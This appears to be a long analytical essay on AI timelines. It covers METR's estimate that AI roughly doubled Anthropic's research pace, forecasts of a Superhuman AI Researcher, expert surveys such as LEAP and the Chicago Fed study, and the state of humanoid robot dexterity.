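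METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR doesn't think they can explain how long it has lasted, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* AI helped mostly by assisting people. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

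Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

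METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access, a weakness that critics raise in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Its team members didn't fully agree with each other, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

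### How solid is "twice as fast"?

The philosopher Toby Ord finds a smaller speedup in the public scores. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is 1.4 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked too slow, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

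Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but readers still can't check the unpublished evidence. On the public evidence alone, 1.4 is about as believable as 2. But METR's endorsement is a good reason to lean towards 2, since its staff saw the unpublished data and many had not expected a large acceleration.

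The gap between 1.4 and 2 is larger than it looks because research labour is only one cause of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines hardware and software progress into one measure, "effective compute". A model trained on twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much to reach the same performance, has four times the effective compute. If hardware growth stays the same, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires software to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds.

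Better software also needs experiments, so under Cotra's square-root formula labour must speed up by the square of the software gain. Cotra uses a software gain of two to three times, which requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Using Ord's 1.4 in the first part of the same calculation gives only about threefold.

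Staff at Anthropic report numbers close to Cotra's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But those figures came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. In May METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

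Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is roughly two years of progress in one, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

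### From a doubled pace to dates in 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index's growth to a baseline of 1 gives about this figure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%. The speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

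| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

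The authors also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because most of them use data about the same company over the same year. The February date is the least convincing. The authors got it by discarding more than 96% of the runs of even their most aggressive model and relying on the rest. If METR's estimate is too high, they kept the wrong runs. And if the model mispredicted 2026 because its structure is wrong, filtering its runs won't fix the structure. The authors say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

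Other people who follow the subject closely also changed their forecasts, though not always by as much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's fast progress in mathematics.

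### What could slow the feedback

Experiments take time to run, however fast the researchers think. Suppose a project takes 30 days of thinking and coding, then 30 days of training a model. Researchers who worked ten times faster would finish in 33 days instead of 60. Even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait 30 days for the training, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

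Cotra's square-root formula has no such ceiling, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as productive even without extra computers. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which model is more accurate. Better judgement can loosen the limit set by computing power, since researchers who pick the right experiments need fewer of them and can sometimes learn as much from smaller, quicker ones.

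METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies that software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which exceeds the twofold ceiling in the example. If METR is right, either waiting takes up less than half of the research, or researchers have found ways around it. Ord's figure of 1.4 implies that software is improving only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which would be under the ceiling.

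METR looked for bottlenecks in computing power, experiments, data and algorithmic progress, and saw no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times as more information came in, and it isn't confident in the result. In August, the AI Futures Project updated its simulations to account for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulations.

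The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the work would go ten times as fast, and could go no faster until AI took over some of the remainder. At 99%, the limit would be a hundredfold. The last few per cent may be the hardest to automate because they include the least routine work.

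This provides a check on the claim that Anthropic's researchers already work ten times as fast. In August, Claude did a quarter of the work from start to finish. Even if Claude took no time, that alone would speed up research by only a third. Nearly all of a tenfold gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters. That is possible, since METR heard that assistance was the main source of the speed-up, and Anthropic's models have improved since August. But it would be a very large gain from assistance, so a figure well below ten seems more likely.

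Even if AI can't yet do some research tasks, there could still be a period of dangerous or very rapid progress, because a tenfold increase in research labour would be enormous. But the remaining tasks make it harder to predict when research will go from being much faster to needing no people. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a less demanding standard than full automation, because its definition allows AI to be worse than people at some research tasks as long as it makes up for them elsewhere.

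Some of the recent speed may also have come from one-time gains, such as rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this boost would fade but still gave a median of three years to AGI. If METR is right about Anthropic, the expected slowdown hadn't reached the company by October. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks might miss a slowdown in messier work, though METR thinks they may also understate gains in real-world impact.

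The researcher Ege Erdil is among the forecasters who expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of similarly capable AI before 2028. The two sides disagree less about the near-term risk than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, partly because those dates refer to different milestones. Someone who accepted Erdil's forecast would still have to plan for a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years.

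## What surveys of experts and forecasters say

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates come from a handful of people who build models of AI research. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom give much later dates. In spring 2026 the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI in 2050. The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from differences in what counted as success, what the questions assumed and when people answered them.

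### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from four groups: computer scientists who study AI, economists, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers. The institute looked for people a government would be likely to consult, based on evidence such as citations, papers at leading conferences, and jobs at companies that build advanced models. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

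Most earlier surveys questioned authors at AI conferences once and did not reward them for accuracy. LEAP publishes detailed criteria for deciding the outcome of each question, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, and pays panellists more if their forecasts prove accurate. It uses scoring rules that reward honesty, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%.

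Such a bonus can't do much to improve forecasts about 2050, because nobody will know the answer for decades. LEAP therefore also includes questions about the next few years, so that the institute can check whether the people who answer those most accurately hold different views about the long run.

The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track whether they change their minds. They have twice forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

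The panel's main weakness is that few people agree to join. Of the about 4,000 people on the institute's lists for the four groups, 280 (7%) took part. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel resembles their original target list, and the main results hardly change. But weighting can correct only for recorded traits, so it won't remove the bias if people who find AI exciting are more willing to spend 44 minutes a month on a survey about it.

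### The panel's forecast for AGI

The experts' median of 2050 comes from the panel's spring survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It uses the demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The Forecasting Research Institute also required the system to be commercially available and used human performance in 2025 as the benchmark.

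Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that such AI will arrive before 2100, but the superforecasters' median arrival year, if it does, is 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the experts' answers imply overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still not qualify if it couldn't do a diplomat's desk work. A footnote to the results describes AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill but not on every task, so anyone who quotes the dates should include the full definition.

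The same survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The typical expert therefore expects AI to do a day's programming fairly reliably about 20 years before it can do every desk job. Forecasts that extrapolate directly from METR's time horizons to AGI depend on this interval being short, which most of the panel evidently doesn't expect. The panel may be too cautious about software, though. The three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were horizons of three to three and a half hours, and before the survey closed, a new model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

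### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey on how AI would affect the US economy. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it.

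Respondents divided 100% probability among three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. The table shows some examples from each scenario and the average probabilities.

| Scenario | Cognitive tasks | Physical tasks | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews research like a capable PhD student; does half of day-long freelance programming jobs | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
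| Moderate | Does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs; quickly improves solar cells in automated laboratories | Washes dishes as fast as people; drives anywhere people can | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance programmers and paralegals; cuts years of research to months or days | Helps in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

An ability counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do rather than whether it is deployed, and respondents were reminded that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of a working system.

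Each scenario also ties cognitive progress to physical progress, so the 14% for the rapid scenario is a poor guide to how likely economists thought rapid cognitive progress was. Someone who expected excellent mathematical software and clumsy robots had to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall. That combination is roughly what exists in December 2026, with AI proving famous conjectures while robots fumble drinks cans.

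When the survey asked for an overall forecast, without assuming any scenario, the median in every group was growth of 2.4% or 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, about the same as now. Assuming the rapid scenario raised the forecasts:

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
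| Public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years. At the economists' 3.5% it doubles in 20 years, and at the AI experts' 5.3% in 13. These differences are large over a lifetime, but 3.5% is within the range of growth after the Second World War, so the economists expect a strikingly small effect from machines that beat people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Economists explained their overall forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. They were also uncertain, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they differ on how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they differ on how soon it will arrive. If so, knowing the exact date of AGI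 would not settle most of the disagreement about growth.

### How wording changes the answer

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, now mainly of historical interest, shows how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. Its median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2047, according to Karger and colleagues. Its date for AI that could automate all human jobs was 2116, which a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites to show how cautious experts are. But jobs consist of tasks, so AI that can do every task can do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first. Respondents may have thought of tests when asked about tasks, and of nurses and judges when asked about jobs. Depending on which question is used, the survey can be cited as evidence that researchers expect human-level AI by mid-century or in the next century.

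Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year. In the 2016 round of the same survey, researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when the answer would have been about 50% if the format made no difference. Asking for a year tends to produce earlier dates. LEAP used that format for AGI, so asking for a probability might have put its median later than 2050.

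LEAP's version of the three-scenario question caused a dispute. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share, which can differ a lot from the probability of rapid progress.

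Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote share for "rapid" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 26% of the panel to exaggerate it and choose "rapid", so he gives the same forecast as Ana.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still score the forecasts by counting votes. titotal accepts that this is a good reason to ask about votes, but would also have asked directly for the probability. That would have been better, because some panellists probably answered the direct question anyway, as at least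 one superforecaster has admitted doing. The 23% therefore probably mixes vote shares with probabilities, and correcting the report can't separate them.

The Chicago paper's version is closer to an ordinary probability, but it also asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. Neither survey had an option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario. One commenter on titotal's post argued that this made fast progress look normal, because even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee.

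### Why one group says 2027 and another 2050

The median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, falls between the two. It was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Group | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 2033 |
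| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions explain some of the gap, but most of it remains when the milestones are similar. The 2027 date is for AI that does a company's AI research better than its best people could alone, which is only one kind of desk work. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That milestone is at least roughly as demanding as LEAP's AGI, to which LEAP's experts give only about a 20% chance by 2039.

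The forecasts are also based on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, so allowing for a slowdown would make its dates later. LEAP's median assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is later, at about 2057. Removing both assumptions would not bring the forecasts close together.

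Timing accounts for a few more years of the difference. LEAP's panel answered before METR's staff had studied Anthropic from the inside and before the autumn's run of mathematical proofs. The AI Futures Project's own dates were also later then. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that its authors expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Forecasts can move a long way. The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and has since come much closer, although it moved two years later in the year to February 2026. LEAP's panel would probably give earlier dates if asked again now, but its rating of AI's importance rose by only 0.2 points in nine months, so a jump to 2027 seems unlikely.

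Forecasts probably depend on who makes them, but profession doesn't explain much of the difference. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Self-selection is a more likely source of bias, because people who already expect AGI soon are more inclined to spend years modelling its arrival or to volunteer forecasts about it on a website.

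Forecasters still disagree widely about AI itself, including within LEAP. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question in November 2026. The forecasters who expect AGI soonest mostly think that AI will speed up its own development and that skill at software and mathematics will carry over to other work. LEAP's forecasts put 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AGI, which suggests that its typical expert doubts at least one of these claims.

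Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to suspect that LEAP's dates are too late. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can master every desk job, because that depends on the least predictable and least documented kinds of work as well as the tasks researchers can easily test.

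### Anthropic staff and the US public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the US public mostly the same questions. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, with the public's answers weighted to represent the country. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. NDTV reports that the public's figure had risen to 44% by September.

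Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thinks that current AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But about 90% of staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each task in the survey, between 19% and 40% of the public think that AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

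Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%. Anthropic employs many programmers, whose work suits AI unusually well, but that explains only a little of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports a figure of 33% for US workers in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for those who use AI regularly.

Experience with AI may explain more. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who have never used AI tools, 28% expect AI to be capable of at least seven of these tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who use AI regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. People who expect a lot of AI are also more likely to use it or apply for a job at Anthropic, so these figures don't prove that using AI raises expectations. Anthropic's staff also have a reason to be optimistic, because the company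 sells AI and its value depends on high expectations. But they see unreleased models and watch AI do a growing share of their own research. Their answers are useful evidence about where AI research is heading but much weaker evidence about hospitals, schools or courts.

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Forecasts of economic growth, however, depend heavily on how they are obtained. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that when Anthropic fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4% a year for the late 2020s. A change of mood in the six months or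 so between the surveys is unlikely to have more than doubled the figure. More probably, people who forecast growth directly don't expect all the time that AI could save to turn into extra output by 2030.

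## What robots can and cannot do

At an event in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record with a run of 8.86 seconds, shortly before another run of 8.64 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's event took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI. But robots still struggle to pick up objects they haven't seen before.

The record shows how fast a machine can go when engineers build it for one task. Rediff's *Tiangong Ultra* (2026) explains that the winning robot took more than 50 short, quick steps to Bolt's 41, and that its motors don't tire, so it could hold its top speed to the end. It started poorly, from an upright position, and one sports scientist estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds earlier. It also couldn't change direction effectively. An analyst in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt*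 attributes such records mostly to mechanical optimisation for a single task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

### Moravec's paradox

Machines mastered chess decades ago but still struggle to pick up the pieces, even though people find the game much harder. This mismatch is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds AI models for robots, offers two explanations. The first is that evolution prepared human brains for handling objects, so people don't notice how much work it involves. The second is that people can't put the skill into words. Nobody can describe how to scrub a greasy pan well enough for a programmer to code it, and the web text that language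 models learn from contains little about it. If the second explanation is the main one, the paradox is largely due to a shortage of data and should weaken as companies collect more.

Running and dancing are easier for robots than handling objects because the surroundings hardly react. As one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". A dancing robot mainly has to predict how its own body will move, but to tidy a room it must also predict how a pillow, a bag of crisps or a glass of water will behave when lifted, and some of these change shape in its grip. Most useful physical work involves handling objects, so being able to do a backflip is weak evidence that a robot could do a warehouse job.

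### How robots learn

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers first train them on a broad mix of recorded activity from several sources (pretraining) and then on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning).

- **Remote operation.** A person steers the robot through a task, often by moving a second copy of it or by wearing a headset. The person repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. The movements suit the robot exactly, but the operator can feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.
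- **Handheld or wearable grippers.** People do ordinary work with pincers like a robot's, which record their movements. This needs no robot, so it is cheaper.
- **Video.** Tesla's workers have worn helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts. Video is cheaper still, but doesn't record how hard anyone pressed.
- **Simulation.** The robot practises in a virtual copy of a room. Practice is fast and breaks nothing, but the virtual objects have to behave like real ones.

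Language models learned from a vast supply of text on the web that people had already written for other reasons. Robots have no comparable source, so someone has to produce their training data on purpose. Trendflows' *The 99% Line* reports that the start-up Generalist increased its collection of robot data from about 270,000 hours in November 2025 to more than 500,000 by the following spring. At 2,000 hours a year, the larger total is more than 250 years of full-time work for one person. MGR Online's *แซงหน้า Nvidia! สตาร์ตอัปจีนคว้าอันดับ 1 หุ่นยนต์ระดับโลก ท่ามกลางศึกเทคโนโลยีเดือด* reports that public authorities in Beijing and Shenzhen have set up "data factories" to collect more.

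### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, with a bronze, a silver and a gold challenge in each of five events. They include going through a self-closing door, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away. About three and a half months after he published the challenges, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them.

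The result is good evidence of broad ability because Holson chose the tasks, not Physical Intelligence. The company fine-tuned its existing model on less than nine hours of data for most tasks, and used 176 successful examples for the sock. A model with no robot pretraining completed none of the tasks after the same fine-tuning, which supports the view that data is the bottleneck.

The robot was still far from human-level, with a 52% success rate and a pace mostly four to ten times slower than a person's. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a Chinese company's robot had peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot.

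Holson published a harder set of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them.

### Brooks's case against today's humanoids

Physical Intelligence expects more data to produce general skill. Brooks disagrees, because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind. His argument in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, has six steps:

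1. A humanoid that can take over any manual job has to match human hands. Humanoid companies accept this, since it is their reason for copying the human body.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first prepared the data in ways that suit each one. For example, they split sound into frequency bands and text into fragments of words.
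4. Engineers could do this because people already had ways to record, store and replay sound, pictures and writing. No such technology exists for touch.
5. Tesla and Figure, another humanoid company, are relying on video, which leaves touch out.
6. Robots learn a direct link from what their sensors register to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so robots may also be learning the wrong thing.

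Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has faced investors who prefer humanoids.

For the second step, Brooks cites an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Each fingertip normally has about 1,000 receptors that respond to pressure.

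The experiment shows that touch matters to someone who has always relied on it, but as one reader of the essay objected, a machine could learn the same task from other sensors. Another reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is well below what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag they can't see into. This is a good answer for hidden objects, but in many other jobs a camera can show what the robot is holding.

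The third step is weaker because it generalises from three successes. Brooks himself says that language models succeeded without the physical experience everyone had expected them to need. Robots may likewise need less touch for dexterity than people use.

Results for robots with fingers do suggest that fine control of force is a weak point. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these success rates for a humanoid with five-fingered hands:

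| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The gap between the two bulb tasks fits Brooks's account, since someone screwing in a bulb usually finds the thread by feel. Google has since begun to address the lack of touch data. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, learned partly from a dataset with 5,000 hours of handling objects, which gives different robots a shared sense of touch. If touch data is what robots lacked, Brooks will have been right about the problem but too pessimistic about how long companies would take to address it.

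### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, is the best reply so far to Brooks's claim that robot hands in impressive videos don't generalise well beyond the task shown. It describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single example. A person does the task once with handheld grippers, and a recording of 3 to 12 seconds goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task with no further training.

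Across ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Five minutes of examples and very little training raised this to 83%. The model also improvised. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it swept with a banana when it had no brush. When it had a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl.

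These results are strong evidence against the claim that robots can learn only one task at a time. They are weaker evidence about dexterity, because the tasks take seconds and the people who supplied the examples used pincers instead of fingers. The training data also records real contact with objects, so it is richer than the video that Brooks criticised. His forecast is about profitable humanoids, which would have to work reliably at a reasonable cost, and a score of 59% on short tasks falls far short of that.

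### New objects and new rooms

The ability to generalise matters commercially because conventional machines already do most jobs that never vary. Companies therefore look for jobs that vary too much for those machines, but not so much that an AI model fails. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to put each box into a chute, although its maker says newer ones are twice as fast. Each new product required five more minutes of training. That is manageable in a warehouse but awkward in a home, where the robot would have to handle unfamiliar objects all day.

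Changes in a robot's surroundings used to cause more trouble, and different lighting could make a demonstration fail. Generalist's chief executive says his company has basically solved this for different backgrounds, but he is less sure about objects that work differently. For example, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not manage one with buckles. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot whose makers bought many carpets after it tripped on a rough, high-friction one, having walked well on nearly every other surface.

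### Tasks longer than a few minutes

Impressive robot demonstrations mostly show tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, while rebuilding an engine or assembling a kitchen takes hours. Memory is one obstacle to longer tasks, because a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day and the model has to compress what it has seen. As of September 2026, Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember up to 15 minutes by turning earlier observations into text.

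Errors are another obstacle because they add up, so a robot needs to be extremely reliable at small actions before it can do a long job. NVIDIA reports that S1, a model from the start-up Skild AI, can learn an unfamiliar task of up to ten minutes from one video and succeeds at about 66% of the steps. If each step were independent and the robot couldn't retry, it would complete a ten-step task only 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). Under the same assumptions, a robot with 99% success per step would complete ten steps 90% of the time and 50 steps 61% of the time. S1 should do better than 1.6% in practice, since it can recover from some mistakes.

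Some robotics companies hope that general-purpose language models will handle the planning while a specialised model moves the arms. Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November 2026, suggests that planning is only part of the difficulty. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that nine leading AI models tried 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed five jobs when controlling free-floating grippers and a movable camera, but no model completed any when controlling a simulated robot with a body and two arms. The best result on short, separate tasks was 46 out of 80.

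### Language models in a robot's body

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate program keeps the robot balanced. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms and lighting.

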